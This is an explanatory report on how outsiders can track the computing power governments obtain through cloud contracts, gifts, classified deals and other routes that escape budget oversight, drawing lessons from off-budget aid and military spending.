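# Tracking compute that governments obtain through private cloud contracts outside budget oversight

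## Basic terms: compute, cloud contracts and government budgets

Compute is the computing power used to train or run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes from specialised chips that sit by the thousand in data centres. A government can buy the chips or rent time on someone else's, and renting has become common. US federal agencies spend more than $10 billion a year on cloud services of every kind, according to *Cloud Computing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Only part of that money pays for AI, but such totals also omit some of the compute that governments use, because a company donated it or a partner shared its own machine.

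A machine that a government owns is fairly easy to find because it has a purchase price and stands in a building. Rented compute leaves much less evidence. This section introduces terms needed to judge whether anyone outside the deal can monitor rented compute as well as they can monitor money that passes through a government's budget. The terms come from how engineers measure compute and how treasuries track money.

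### Measuring compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of them, and researchers give the size of a training run as its total FLOP. (Confusingly, chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for speed, meaning FLOP per second.)

Companies rent out chips by time rather than by FLOP, so the usual commercial unit is the chip-hour, the use of one AI chip for one hour. Renting 100 chips for ten hours comes to 1,000 chip-hours, as does renting ten chips for 100 hours. The amount of arithmetic done in a chip-hour depends on the chip and on its utilisation, which is the share of its peak speed that a real job achieves. Chips spend a good deal of time waiting for data, so utilisation is below 100 percent. In one chip-hour, a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly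 that of Nvidia's widely used H100, would do 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP at full utilisation and 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP at 40 percent.

US export controls use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which rates what a chip could do at full speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs those controls, adopted TPP in October 2023. The earlier measure multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, but a commenter had pointed out that the industry did not agree on what counted as an "operation". TPP uses the same multiplication but specifies how to count operations.

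TPP is a rating for a single chip, and aggregate TPP is the sum of the ratings of many chips. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that 12 million aggregate TPP equals the full power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. That works out to about 16,000 TPP per chip.

Capacity and use are easy to confuse. Those 750 chips supply 18,000 chip-hours over a day and about 6.6 million over a year, but their aggregate TPP is the same in both cases. A cap on TPP limits how large a machine a customer can use at one time, while a cap on FLOP limits the total computation they can do. A report that a ministry "has" 12 million TPP is of little use unless it also states for how long.

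### What a cloud provider sells

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing power from data centres it runs. The standard definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where Mell and Grance, in *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, describe on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources, which a customer can take up and release with little effort. They distinguish three service models:

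- **Infrastructure.** The provider supplies servers, storage and networks, and the customer installs and runs everything else.
- **Platform.** The provider also supplies the operating system and the tools for building software.
- **Software.** The provider supplies a finished application, such as email or a chatbot, together with everything underneath it.

Infrastructure is the easiest of these to count compute for. A bill for infrastructure typically lists a type of machine and a number of hours, which can be converted to chip-hours. A bill for software is more likely to list a number of users or a volume of text. Software also runs on chips, but the same chips may serve many other customers in the same minute, and only the provider can tell how much chip time each customer used.

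Customers also choose whether to pay for what they use (on-demand service) or commit to a certain amount for a fixed term at a discount (reserved service). They pay for reserved service whether or not they use it, so the bill is a less reliable guide to how much computing they did. Officials at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told GAO that reservations and a few other measures, such as switching machines off on a schedule, had saved the agency about 40 percent a year. When the US Army began watching its cloud costs in real time, it found idle virtual machines, which it had presumably been paying for, and turned them off.

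Because providers charge by use, they have to keep usage records, which are metered logs of which account used which resources, when and at what price. Few government purchases produce such detailed records. But the provider initially holds the log, and each customer normally sees only its own part of it.

In this report, a "private cloud contract" is a cloud contract with a private company. But engineers use "private cloud" to mean a service set up for one organisation alone, perhaps in that organisation's own building, and "public cloud" to mean a service open to any customer. A private cloud contract can therefore be for public cloud service, and many governments sign contracts of this kind.

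An intermediary is a reseller, contractor or other company that stands between the cloud provider and the real user. The US Air Force, for example, buys cloud computing through a reseller and a lead contractor, under an arrangement with more than 400 line items. Intermediaries can bring discounts and extra support. But officials who bought through a reseller told GAO that they had no direct relationship with the provider and so expected trouble getting software records from it.

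### One purchase, from appropriation to audit

Suppose a US research agency wants to train a model and expects to need a million chip-hours at $3 each. The figures are invented, but the money follows the usual path. The White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026), a chapter of the annual budget documents, describes that path from the vote in Congress to the payment.

Congress first passes an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit up to a set amount, say $10 million, only for purposes the law names, such as research computing. Congress votes on the authority to make these commitments, not directly on the resulting spending. The President's budget office then releases the funds in portions, by quarter or by project.

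Next, a contracting officer signs a contract that lets the agency order up to $50 million of cloud services over five years. This maximum, called the contract ceiling, is usually the number in the press release, but it commits the government to very little. When the agency orders its million chip-hours, it incurs an obligation, a legal commitment to pay, of $3 million. The agency reports the contract to a public database under a product and service code, the one code each federal contract gets for its main purchase.

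The engineers run their jobs and need only 800,000 chip-hours. The provider meters this usage and sends an invoice for $2.4 million, which the government pays. The other $600,000 stays committed until the agency uses or releases it. Auditors may later review the whole process.

| Stage | Amount in the example | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | $10 million | Everyone, since it is public law |
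| Contract ceiling | $50 million | Agency and provider; often the public |
| Obligation | $3 million | Agency and budget office; the public through the contract database |
| Use | 800,000 chip-hours | Provider; the agency's own account managers |
| Invoice | $2.4 million | Provider, agency and any reseller |
| Payment | $2.4 million | Agency and treasury; the public mostly in totals |
| Audit | Any of the above | Auditors; legislature and public if the auditors publish |

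The public figures for this one purchase are all in dollars and range from $2.4 million to $50 million. Chip-hours appear only when the compute is used, a stage that outsiders do not see.

A contract's obligations and payments can also differ widely in a given year without anybody having made a mistake, because payments come later. Salaries are paid within weeks of being obligated, but payments for a major procurement can trail the obligation by several years. In its budget proposal for 2027, the White House expected 22 percent of that year's new spending authority, some $1.8 trillion, to be paid out only in later years. Audits come later still. GAO worked on its cloud report from April 2024 to June 2026.

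Even so, money that takes this route is hard to lose track of completely, because several parties keep records of it. An auditor can compare the agency's payments with the provider's receipts and look for an explanation where they differ. This is called reconciliation, and it works only when the records are independent of each other. Records of compute often are not, because the provider's meter produces the log and the invoice is based on the log. An invoice that matches the log therefore shows only that the provider copied its own figure correctly. An agency can check the figure itself only if it keeps its own record of the jobs it ran.

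### On-budget and off-budget

The recipient is the body that gets the use of money or compute, whether or not its own accounts show it. The imaginary purchase above is on-budget because the recipient's government used its own budget system to plan, approve, pay for and record it and open it to audit. Compute is off-budget when it misses one or more of those stages. Compute can therefore be off-budget to different degrees, so it is useful to know which stages it missed.

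If the provider in the example instead donates the million chip-hours as credits, the agency can train the same model using in-kind compute, meaning computing power that a recipient gets without a matching payment. Federal accounts record gifts of money as offsets against spending. But an outlay, the official measure of US government spending, is a payment that settles an obligation. The donated compute produces no outlay because the agency has neither committed nor paid any money.

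An allied government may also pay the bill. Its parliament approves the money and its auditors can inspect it, so the spending is on-budget for the ally but off-budget for the recipient. This can be lawful, and the ally may well publish every figure. The recipient's parliament could still miss the spending, because nobody asked it for the money.

Spending can be off-budget and still be public. US law uses the term more narrowly, for Social Security and the Postal Service, which it excludes from the official budget totals. The White House publishes their outlays alongside the rest of federal spending, and in 2025 they came to $1,432 billion, about a fifth of the federal total. A classified programme, by contrast, can pass through every stage of the budget process, reviewed by legislators and auditors with the right clearances, without being disclosed to the public.

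### Why track compute as well as money

A legislature controls a government largely by controlling its money. An agency can get around that control by using donated compute for work that the legislature declined to fund. Renting compute also weakens the control, but less visibly. For a major purchase, US agencies generally have to request enough money at the outset to pay in full for a usable stage of the project, so a proposal for a large government computer comes before Congress as one visible decision. If an agency rents the same capacity, it can include the expense in its request for running costs, which usually covers a single year, along with everything else the agency consumes.

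A legislature seems to have no more need to count chip-hours for routine office computing than to count kilowatt-hours. The case for counting them is stronger where the amount of compute determines what an agency can do, such as whether it can train a large model of its own. The US budget system already allocates federal employment along with dollars, and a legislature could treat chip-hours the same way.

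Spending is a poor guide for people outside the government who want to know a state's AI capacity. The White House budget office has found that agencies' prices for the same software routinely vary by up to 20 percent, and federal buyers had negotiated special discounts with 19 software and cloud companies by January 2026. Two agencies with equal budgets may therefore get quite different amounts of computing. An inventory of the chips a state owns is also a poor guide, because it leaves out the computing the state rents.

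If states agreed to cap the compute that each may use, but the cap covered only chips they owned, they would have a reason to rent chips instead. The United States has already faced this problem with its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, recounts that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside the rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips might still rent them in a third country.

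BIS changed its policy in November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre that will give more than 12 million aggregate TPP to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or any of about twenty other countries. The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres and includes access through an intermediary, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must also keep records of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. This is one country's law and it is aimed at companies, but a treaty cap on rented compute would also require knowing who each large customer really is and how much capacity it can reach.

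## How spending escapes the recipient's accounts: evidence from aid and military budgets

Long before companies rented out AI chips, governments were receiving goods and services that did not appear in their own accounts. Researchers have studied this most closely in foreign aid and military spending, where they have estimated how much goes unrecorded and governments have tried several ways to record it.

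In aid, the mechanism is simple. Suppose a donor government wants to supply malaria drugs to a poorer country. It could send money to that country's treasury, which would then buy the drugs. More often, the donor pays a company, a charity or an international agency to buy and deliver them. The health ministry gets its drugs, but no cash passes through the recipient's treasury. As with donated compute, the government's accounts will miss the drugs unless an official makes a special entry. There is also a halfway route, which CABRI's *Putting Aid on Budget* (2009) describes in a guide for donors and governments: the donor pays a ministry directly, and the ministry keeps the money in an account outside the regular system. (CABRI, the Collaborative Africa Budget Reform Initiative, is a network of African budget officials.)

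### Seven stages at which aid can be on or off budget

The guide grew out of a larger study, CABRI's *Putting Aid on Budget* (2008), which covers ten African countries. It examines Ghana, Mali, Mozambique, Rwanda and Uganda in depth, and Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania more briefly. The study found that people used "on budget" to mean quite different things, so it split the term into seven stages.

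| Stage | Aid is "on" at this stage if |
|---|---|
| Plan | The ministry that will use it includes it in its strategy and in the papers behind its budget request |
| Budget | The budget documents show the aid and its intended use |
| Parliament | Parliament approves it as part of the government's revenue and spending |
| Treasury | It enters the government's main account, and the government's own systems manage it |
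| Accounting | The government's accounts record it under the government's own categories |
| Audit | The government's auditors examine it |
| Report | The government includes it in its reports after the event |

Aid can go through some of these stages and skip others. In Tanzania, for instance, parliament approved a budget that listed some projects, but donors paid third parties to carry them out, so the money never went through the treasury.

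CABRI also distinguishes between reporting aid and integrating it. A donor reports its aid by telling the finance ministry what it is spending. The aid is integrated only if the government plans, pays out and audits it through its own systems. Donors disagreed about which of these they had promised. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, wanted its programmes to appear in recipients' budget documents but did not insist on using their payment systems, while Sweden's aid agency aimed to use national systems as far as possible. Accurate reporting is enough to show how much a government received, but a parliament needs more than reporting if it wants the power to refuse the aid.

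### How much aid the governments recorded

The best figures for the ten countries come from an international survey of aid paid out in 2005. Its purpose was to monitor the Paris Declaration, an agreement in which donors promised to make more use of recipients' own systems. These are the results for the five countries that CABRI studied in depth, as percentages of the aid that donors paid out for the government sector:

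| Country | In the budget | Through the treasury | In the accounts | Audited by the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 96 | 69 | 61 | 56 |
| Mali | 60 | 32 | 29 | 28 |
| Mozambique | 83 | 40 | 35 | 33 |
| Rwanda | 49 | 37 | 40 | 40 |
| Uganda | 79 | 66 | 48 | 66 |

In every country surveyed, the budget showed more aid than the government later handled, accounted for or audited. Overall, budgets showed 88 percent of the aid, but only 40 percent went through the governments' own systems. The 88 percent figure gives the most weight to the countries with the most aid, and it falls to 42 percent if every country counts equally.

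Even these numbers are probably too high. The survey compared totals, so a budget that left out one project but included another of the same size that never arrived would have scored perfectly. Anyone who reconciles totals instead of individual transactions could miss the same kind of error. Countries also had some freedom to choose their own definitions. Some donors' answers were wrong. In Uganda, the World Bank and others reported that their projects used the government's payment system, but CABRI's researchers found that they did not.

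Budget support, which donors pay into the recipient's treasury without tying it to particular projects, also raises the scores because it is on budget by definition. In Rwanda it made up 36 percent of aid to the government, and the budget showed only about a fifth of the rest. That may have been partly deliberate, since Rwanda's government believed that aid belonged in the budget only if the government had a real say in how to use it. Ethiopia's law, by contrast, required the budget to show all aid, and its budget showed 74 percent.

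Much aid is still missing from recipients' budgets. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects aid statistics from donors, reports in *Making Development Co-operation More Effective Progress Report 2026* (2026) that the share appearing in those budgets fell from 61 percent in 2018 to 41 percent in 2026. The 2005 survey was a separate exercise, so its figures cannot safely be compared with these.

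### Why neither side kept full records

Some of the causes were technical, such as late accounts and incompatible budget categories. But CABRI put more weight on incentives, and people on both the donor and recipient sides had reasons to leave aid off the books.

A donor agency with its own branded project can show its parliament exactly what the money bought. In some agencies, staff also had a better chance of promotion if they could present a large project as their own work. Some donor officials never checked whether their aid appeared in the recipient's budget, which suggests whether it did made no practical difference to them.

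Donors' forecasts were also biased. They were too high for the coming year because donors rarely paid out everything they had committed, and too low for later years because donors counted only existing commitments. Finance officials in Rwanda, Uganda and Ghana learned to revise the short-term forecasts down.

A separate project could give a recipient ministry vehicles, travel, salary top-ups and more freedom from the finance ministry. Mozambique's ministries and provinces also feared that if they declared all their aid, the finance ministry would cut their budgets by the same amount. Ethiopia's federal government did adjust its grants to regions to offset aid they received directly.

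Uganda's ministries once exaggerated the aid they expected, because the finance ministry allocated domestic funds to go with it. Later the government began to count off-budget aid towards each ministry's spending limit, and ministries then under-reported their aid. A separate stocktaking of donor programmes showed how much was missing from their reports. A change in the rules can therefore reverse the direction of the error in a ministry's reports, and an investigator who relies on them should first find out what the ministry stands to gain or lose from what it reports.

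An International Monetary Fund (IMF) deficit target had a similar effect in Mozambique. Aid-funded spending could breach the target unless the money went into investment, so the government had a reason to keep unexpected aid off the budget or to label running costs as investment. The IMF has since changed its approach.

Recipient governments record loans more reliably than grants because they have to plan for repayment. They are least likely to record technical assistance and other aid in kind, which would include donated compute.

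### Following aid through contractors

Recipient governments managed 29 percent of aid themselves in 2020, according to the Center for Global Development's *How Much Foreign Aid Reaches Foreign Governments*. Donor governments managed 22 percent themselves, and international agencies spent 20 percent on projects that donors had specified. Firms and charities in donor countries handled 10 percent, and those in developing countries 3 percent. The other 16 percent went through channels such as international charities and networks. In 2024, civil society organisations received or delivered 12.9 percent ($27 billion) of the aid that donor countries gave directly, according to the OECD's *About the data* (2025).

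These statistics identify only the first organisation to handle the money, which may pass it on. They also don't show whether the aid is in the recipient's budget, since a government can list a project that someone else runs.

Publish What You Fund, a group that campaigns for open aid data, published an attempt to follow the money one step further. Tilley, in *A new frontier in aid transparency*, tried to total the aid that passed through two companies and failed to get a full figure for either. The first was Chemonics, then the largest contractor of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Tilley found three relevant figures for 2021:

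- USAID's report to the OECD showed $569 million of commitments to Chemonics by name.
- The same report showed $2.03 billion of commitments to US companies whose names USAID had redacted.
- The federal database USAspending.gov showed $1.66 billion of spending through Chemonics.

The two figures that name Chemonics differ by about $1.1 billion. Tilley thought much of the redacted money had probably gone to Chemonics too, but could not prove it.

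Matching individual contracts across the two datasets was just as hard. The federal database listed two large Chemonics contracts for health supplies, worth up to $5.8 billion and $2.6 billion. USAID's own project data contained two projects of roughly the right size, but USAID had removed the contractor's name from both and, apparently by mistake, described the larger one as a programme for democracy and economic growth in Ukraine. Tilley also could not tell where the money ended up. The federal database listed Washington as the main place of work for 78 percent of the spending, although the two largest contracts belonged to a global programme against HIV/AIDS and malaria.

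The second company, Adam Smith International, should have been easier to trace because the British government requires its aid contractors to publish project data. Tilley found 58 British government contracts with the company since 2010, worth £764 million. The company's published data covered about 19 percent of that sum. Its accounts gave a total turnover, but it was unclear whether this included work for other governments.

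Both companies worked for several governments. Each government's database could at best show what that government had paid, and nobody published a combined total. USAID has since closed, as ICAI's *The changing global context for development cooperation* (2026) notes, so its 2021 data are now historical. In the decade to 2022, companies and non-profit organisations carried out 60 percent of USAID's $181.5 billion of project work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Assistance* (2024).

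### Off-budget money in military budgets

A finance ministry may miss aid spending because a foreign donor made the payment. Armed forces can also hide money from their own country's finance ministry and parliament. Hendrickson and Ball (2002) examined this practice in *Off-Budget Military Expenditure and Revenue*, focusing on Cambodia, Indonesia, Sierra Leone and Uganda, and concluded that it was more common than generally recognised.

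Some military money never enters the state budget. It may come from army-owned businesses, natural resources, war levies, barter, foreign military aid or crime. Iran, for example, pays for part of its military with oil revenue that stays outside the budget, according to a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) quoted in DEFSEC's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge*.

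Other military money does appear in the budget, but under labels that hide its purpose. A government can put it in a contingency fund, charge weapons to a civilian ministry or use a category too broad to be informative. Hendrickson and Ball also include supplementary budgets, which governments pass on top of the main one. These can be lawful and public, but someone who reads only the main budget will still get the total wrong. *Military expenditure transparency defence inflation and purchasing power parity* (2022), from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, describes how Japan and Taiwan have both used supplementary budgets to raise defence spending.

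A Russian law of February 2022 lets the state direct banks to make cheap loans to companies that supply the war, according to a summary of Craig Kennedy's research in Econbrowser's *The Russian economy how many contingent liabilities* (2025). Suppliers can then produce for the army on borrowed money that does not appear in the defence budget. The Kyiv Post reported that Kennedy, who is at Harvard's Davis Center, put the rise in such lending at $210 billion to $250 billion. The loans did show up in Russian corporate debt, which had grown by 71 percent since mid-2022. The state may still have to pay eventually, because many of the loans could go bad once the fighting stops and the state cancels its orders, as Kennedy warns in *Russia's Hidden War Debt*.

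Secrecy is the most familiar explanation for off-budget military money. According to Transparency International's *Trojan Horse Tactics* (2024), just under half of 86 countries, including 16 of the 40 largest military spenders, publish either no defence spending figures or only very broad ones. One reason is a belief that national security exempts defence from normal standards of openness. Hendrickson and Ball point instead to political power: leaders who decide alone, armies with a large role in the economy, and finance ministries too weak to challenge them. They argue that a government can keep sensitive details confidential and still hold its military to account.

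### How outsiders estimate the missing part

Estimates of military spending usually start with the official defence budget and add military items from elsewhere. For China, SIPRI's *A New Estimate of China’s Military Expenditure* (2021) examines items including coast guard spending, soldiers' retirement payments, construction, and subsidies to a state-owned electronics company. Much of this information comes from documents that Chinese authorities publish.

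China's official military budget for 2025 was about $246.5 billion, but SIPRI estimated its spending at $335.5 billion and IISS at $341 billion, according to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military*, a guide by the Washington think tank CSIS. These estimates are 36 and 38 percent above the official figure. The US Defense Department gave a much wider range, 32 to 63 percent above the official figure.

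The close agreement between SIPRI and IISS is encouraging, but it would mean less if both worked from the same published documents. The change of method SIPRI made in 2021 also lowered its estimate of China's military spending in 2019 by 142 billion yuan, or about 8 percent. SIPRI had already said its older estimates had "a substantial margin of error", and they included a large amount for research that it had to estimate.

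Another method is to compare two official totals that ought to be close. Transform Defence's *Reassessing SIPRI’s military expenditure estimate for the United Kingdom* (2021) reports a difference of £8.5 billion in 2019 between the cash figure from Britain's Ministry of Defence and the defence spending that Britain reported to NATO. Investigators can ask what explains a gap like this, but it does not prove that anyone hid spending, because the two totals may only cover different items.

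### Remedies and how well they worked

Publishing more data has been the most popular remedy. The International Aid Transparency Initiative runs a voluntary standard for project data and says 1,754 organisations had published under it by the end of 2025. The OECD's *Development partners are strengthening transparency of development co-operation information* reports that the number of donors taking part rose from 43 to 58 between 2016 and 2018. Yet the share of aid recorded in recipients' budgets fell sharply after 2018. Public databases help outside researchers, but a finance ministry needs the figures in its own categories, for its own financial year and before it closes the budget.

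Many recipients have therefore built their own aid databases. CABRI found that Mozambique's was useful but that a more ambitious one in Ethiopia was not yet working as a shared resource. Most of the countries the OECD surveyed for its 2026 report now have such a system, but some do not fully work, and donors fill them in only partly.

Tanzania found a way to record aid in kind in the government's accounts. The project reports the value of the goods or services to its ministry and supplies the evidence. The ministry then files the form it would use to request money, with proof that the donor has already paid. Once the budget office approves the form, the accountant general issues a dummy payment notice, which records the expenditure without moving any cash. In 2005, 61 percent of Tanzania's aid appeared in its accounts, the same share as in Ghana and a higher share than in the other eight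 countries. Budget support explains part of that result, and the method still depends on the project to report honestly what it received.

Better budget codes can also help. If each entry shows both the source of the money and its use, a donor can follow its own contribution without keeping it in a separate account. Mali gave some donors' funds separate budget lines for this purpose. Mozambique began to merge the government's many bank accounts into one, and by 2007 several large donor funds for health, education and agriculture were passing through it. Software has been less dependable. CABRI cites a review of 34 World Bank projects to computerise government finances. The projects took seven years on average, only 21 percent succeeded, and the reviewers expected 6 percent to last.

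Audit rights did little good where aid was missing from the records. The law in both Tanzania and Kenya required government auditors to examine all aid, but in practice they usually covered only what was already in the budget and accounts. Even a small check can expose off-budget aid, however. Uganda's auditor-general tested a sample in 2004/05 and found almost $24 million that donors had paid to projects outside the approved budget.

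The record on military spending is worse. The United Nations asks its members to report their military spending each year, but only 30 had done so for 2021 when SIPRI checked. SIPRI also recounts that donors tried to limit how much recipients spent on their armed forces, and that by 1997 there was evidence this policy was failing. Hendrickson and Ball explain that when donors focus on total military spending, a government has a reason to hide part of it. A cap on compute could likewise give governments a reason to hide some of their use.

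### The case for keeping money off budget

Donors have legitimate reasons for avoiding a recipient's systems. Money sent through a weak treasury may arrive late or be spent on something else, and in several of the countries that CABRI studied, actual spending differed widely from the approved budget. Emergency aid cannot wait for the next budget. A project with a detailed list of tasks also lets the donor's auditors check each cost, which is one reason the United States preferred projects, according to the Congressional Research Service. Aid that bypasses a government is also harder for its leaders to steal.

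The usual objection is that when donors bypass weak government systems, those systems stay weak. Separate arrangements for aid take up officials' time, make projects accountable to the donor instead of the local parliament, and often collapse when the funding ends. Uganda's experience supports this view: donors sent money through local governments that started with very little capacity, and those governments became better at handling it, though they also had strong political backing and a capable finance ministry.

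The quality of a recipient's financial systems also explains only part of how much donors use them. The World Bank rated Vietnam's financial management higher than Bangladesh's (4.0 against 3.0), but 53 percent of aid to Bangladesh used the government's own systems, compared with 32 percent of aid to Vietnam. CABRI suspected that political relationships played a part.

The case for keeping aid money out of the recipient's treasury is much stronger than the case for leaving it out of the government's plan, budget or accounts. CABRI makes this distinction in its Mozambique study of large roads, bridges and power projects, where the donor might reasonably handle the money itself while the government still includes the project in its plans and budget. Publishing details can put people at risk in some places, but Tilley's answer was to redact those details and leave the rest of a global programme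 visible.

### Four questions for any flow

An investigator can reduce all this to four questions: who pays, who benefits, whose books show it, and who may audit it.

| Flow | Who pays? | Who benefits? | Whose books show it? | Who may audit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs from a donor's contractor | Donor | Recipient's health service | Donor's and contractor's | Donor's auditors |
| The same drugs, with a Tanzanian-style entry | Donor | Recipient's health service | Donor's, contractor's and recipient's | Both governments' auditors |
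| Russia's directed war loans | Banks first, perhaps the state later | Armed forces and their suppliers | Banks' and suppliers' | Bank auditors and supervisors |

If the payer and the beneficiary are different, the payer's books are the place to start. If only one party has a record, an auditor can't reconcile it with another. The last question needs two answers, who has the legal right to inspect the records and who has actually inspected them. In the earlier example of the donated million chip-hours, the cloud provider pays, the research agency benefits and the provider's usage records show the amount. A public auditor would therefore need either access to those records or a log that the agency kept itself.

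## Deciding what to count: the ways a government obtains compute

A search of a government's cloud contracts would reveal a good deal of its compute, but it would miss a supercomputer that a chip company had paid for, and it would show a price of only one dollar for a year of chatbot access for an entire department. A tracker therefore needs to list the ways a government can obtain compute before deciding which to count. There are at least seven, and they leave different evidence.

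| Route | Whose accounts show it | What an outsider may find |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cloud contract | Agency's and provider's | Award notice, ceiling, obligations |
| Compute inside a larger service | Agency's, under the name of the service; contractor's, as a cost | The main contract, often with no mention of compute |
| Agreement outside the procurement rules | Agency's | Announcement and ceiling, few details |
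| Classified contract | Agency's classified accounts | Company names, perhaps a rough total |
| Nominal price, credit or gift | Mainly the provider's | Press releases, later paid renewals |
| Machine financed by a company | Company's; agency's for its own share | The laboratory's pages for users, the building itself |
| State-owned company or sovereign fund | The company's or fund's | Chip orders, export licences, annual reports |

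### Cloud contracts and bundled compute

The US Defense Department signed a direct cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. The four companies share a ceiling of $9 billion, and the contract was due to run until June 2028. Military offices can use it for storage, databases and ordinary software as well as AI, so the ceiling is a poor guide to compute even if they order the full amount. The contract also covers secret and top-secret work, so public records of the orders are unlikely to be complete.

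An agency can also obtain compute without ordering it, when a contractor needs compute to deliver something else. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI purchases at four US agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. Most were for services. In one case, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor offered a chatbot as an extra that GSA had not requested. Anyone reading the contract's main description would see only maintenance software.

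The Army turned down proposals to license AI targeting software for a new combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. Had it accepted, its accounts would have shown a software licence, but not how much computing was involved or whether the chips were in a data centre or in the vehicles. The buyers may not know either. Officials on another Army project told GAO that agencies often budget for training a model but overlook the infrastructure needed to keep it running.

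Small purchases can be just as hard to see. GovLoop's *Shadow Procurement*, an article by a government consultant, describes managers who buy AI tools with a purchase card and teams that charge cloud credits to expenses, in amounts too small to trigger a review. The article suggests checking card and expense records against a list of AI vendors. That would work for an agency's own finance staff, but outsiders rarely have those records. The article gives no estimate of the total, so it is only a reason to expect some undercounting.

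### Agreements outside the procurement rules

Most federal purchases follow a rulebook called the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Congress lets some agencies use "other transaction agreements", which generally fall outside it. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, allowing it to order up to $200 million of work from each, or $800 million in total.

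The Air Force used a less familiar arrangement, a partnership intermediary agreement, to develop a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. It worked through the Wright Brothers Institute, an outside organization that usually helped move technology between the government and industry. A search for the Air Force's contracts with AI companies could easily miss an arrangement like this.

Agencies have good reasons for avoiding the FAR. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, which is a long time in AI. Companies new to government work may also be unwilling to set up the special cost accounting that some contracts require. The money still comes from an appropriation, so these agreements can be entirely on-budget. But outsiders may learn less about what the money bought, and GAO has warned that other transaction agreements could reduce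 accountability and transparency.

### Classified contracts

In November 2020, the CIA chose Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle to supply cloud services to the US intelligence agencies. It did not publish the value of the contract, known as C2E. Press reports at the time suggested that the value could reach tens of billions of dollars over 15 years, but that estimate is too vague to be of more than very little use for tracking compute.

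Governments sometimes disclose the total budget for a secret cloud. In July 2024 Australia announced that it would spend at least A$2 billion on a top-secret cloud that Amazon would build for the country's defence and intelligence agencies. The figure covers about a decade and all kinds of computing, so outsiders cannot convert it directly into chip-hours, but they can compare it with later announcements.

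US government auditors can learn more than outsiders can. GAO found its civilian AI cases largely through public inventories and news reports, but for the Defense Department it worked from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. An outsider has no such list and can't estimate the missing compute by scaling up from the public cases, because the secret ones may be much larger or smaller. Entering the classified route as "unknown", with any published totals beside it, is better than leaving it blank, which readers may take for zero.

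### One-dollar offers, credits and gifts

In August 2025 GSA and OpenAI agreed to offer federal executive agencies ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, for $1 per agency for a year. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) describes this as "essentially no cost". A GSA spokesperson said in Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that the previous government price was $191 per user per year. An agency with 5,000 users would have paid $955,000 for a year before the deal and $1 under it. In similar offers, Google charged 47 cents for Gemini and xAI charged 42 cents for Grok, according to ProPublica.

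Using the old list price in place of the missing one measures access to the product rather than the compute used. If 5,000 people have accounts and 500 of them use the chatbot, the value at list price is the same as if everyone used it all day, though the compute may be very different. GSA had chosen to pay by use for another chatbot service because it did not expect most employees to use it much.

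The same problem affects the government's estimate of its savings. GSA estimates that its AI deals saved about $1.4 billion and gave roughly 3.5 million federal employees access, which works out to about $400 per employee. GSA probably compared the new prices with list prices. If so, an employee who never opened the chatbot adds as much to the estimate as one who relied on it.

Providers have little reason to share their usage records with outsiders. Asked about federal use for IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?*, Google replied that it does not disclose specific agency data or use cases and leaves that to government leaders. Freedom-of-information law also does not apply to private companies (Edwards, 2025, *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*), so a requester would have to ask the agency for whatever usage reports it had kept.

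The one-dollar period is now ending. GSA's new agreement with OpenAI runs for 27 months from October 1, 2026 and gives agencies a 50 percent discount on what they use, with no minimum order. Bills will depend on the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so spending should be a better guide to use, although a dollar will buy twice as much as it would at the ordinary price. Agencies can buy directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces, so anyone tracking their use will have to check all three.

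A free offer can also lead to later spending. In the early 2020s, after a series of cyberattacks, Microsoft promised the US government $150 million in technical services and offered its customers a free security upgrade. ProPublica found that agencies which installed the upgrade were effectively locked in, because switching to a competitor after the trial would have been cumbersome and expensive, and they then paid for higher-priced subscriptions. Microsoft said its only goal had been to answer an urgent government request. These were mostly security services, not AI computing, but a similar jump in an agency's subscription costs may be the first sign in its accounts of something it had already been using for a year or more.

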